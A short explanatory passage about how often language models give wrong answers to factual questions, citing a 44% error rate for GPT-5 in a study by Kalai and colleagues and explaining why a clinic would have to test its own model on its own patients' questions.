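Newer models still make many mistakes on difficult factual questions. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, gave wrong answers to 44% of the short questions in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. A clinic can't use that figure to estimate how often a current model would invent a drug interaction. It would need to test the model it plans to use on questions from its own patients. A pharmacist would need to count the false claims in each reply and work out what share of the claims are false.
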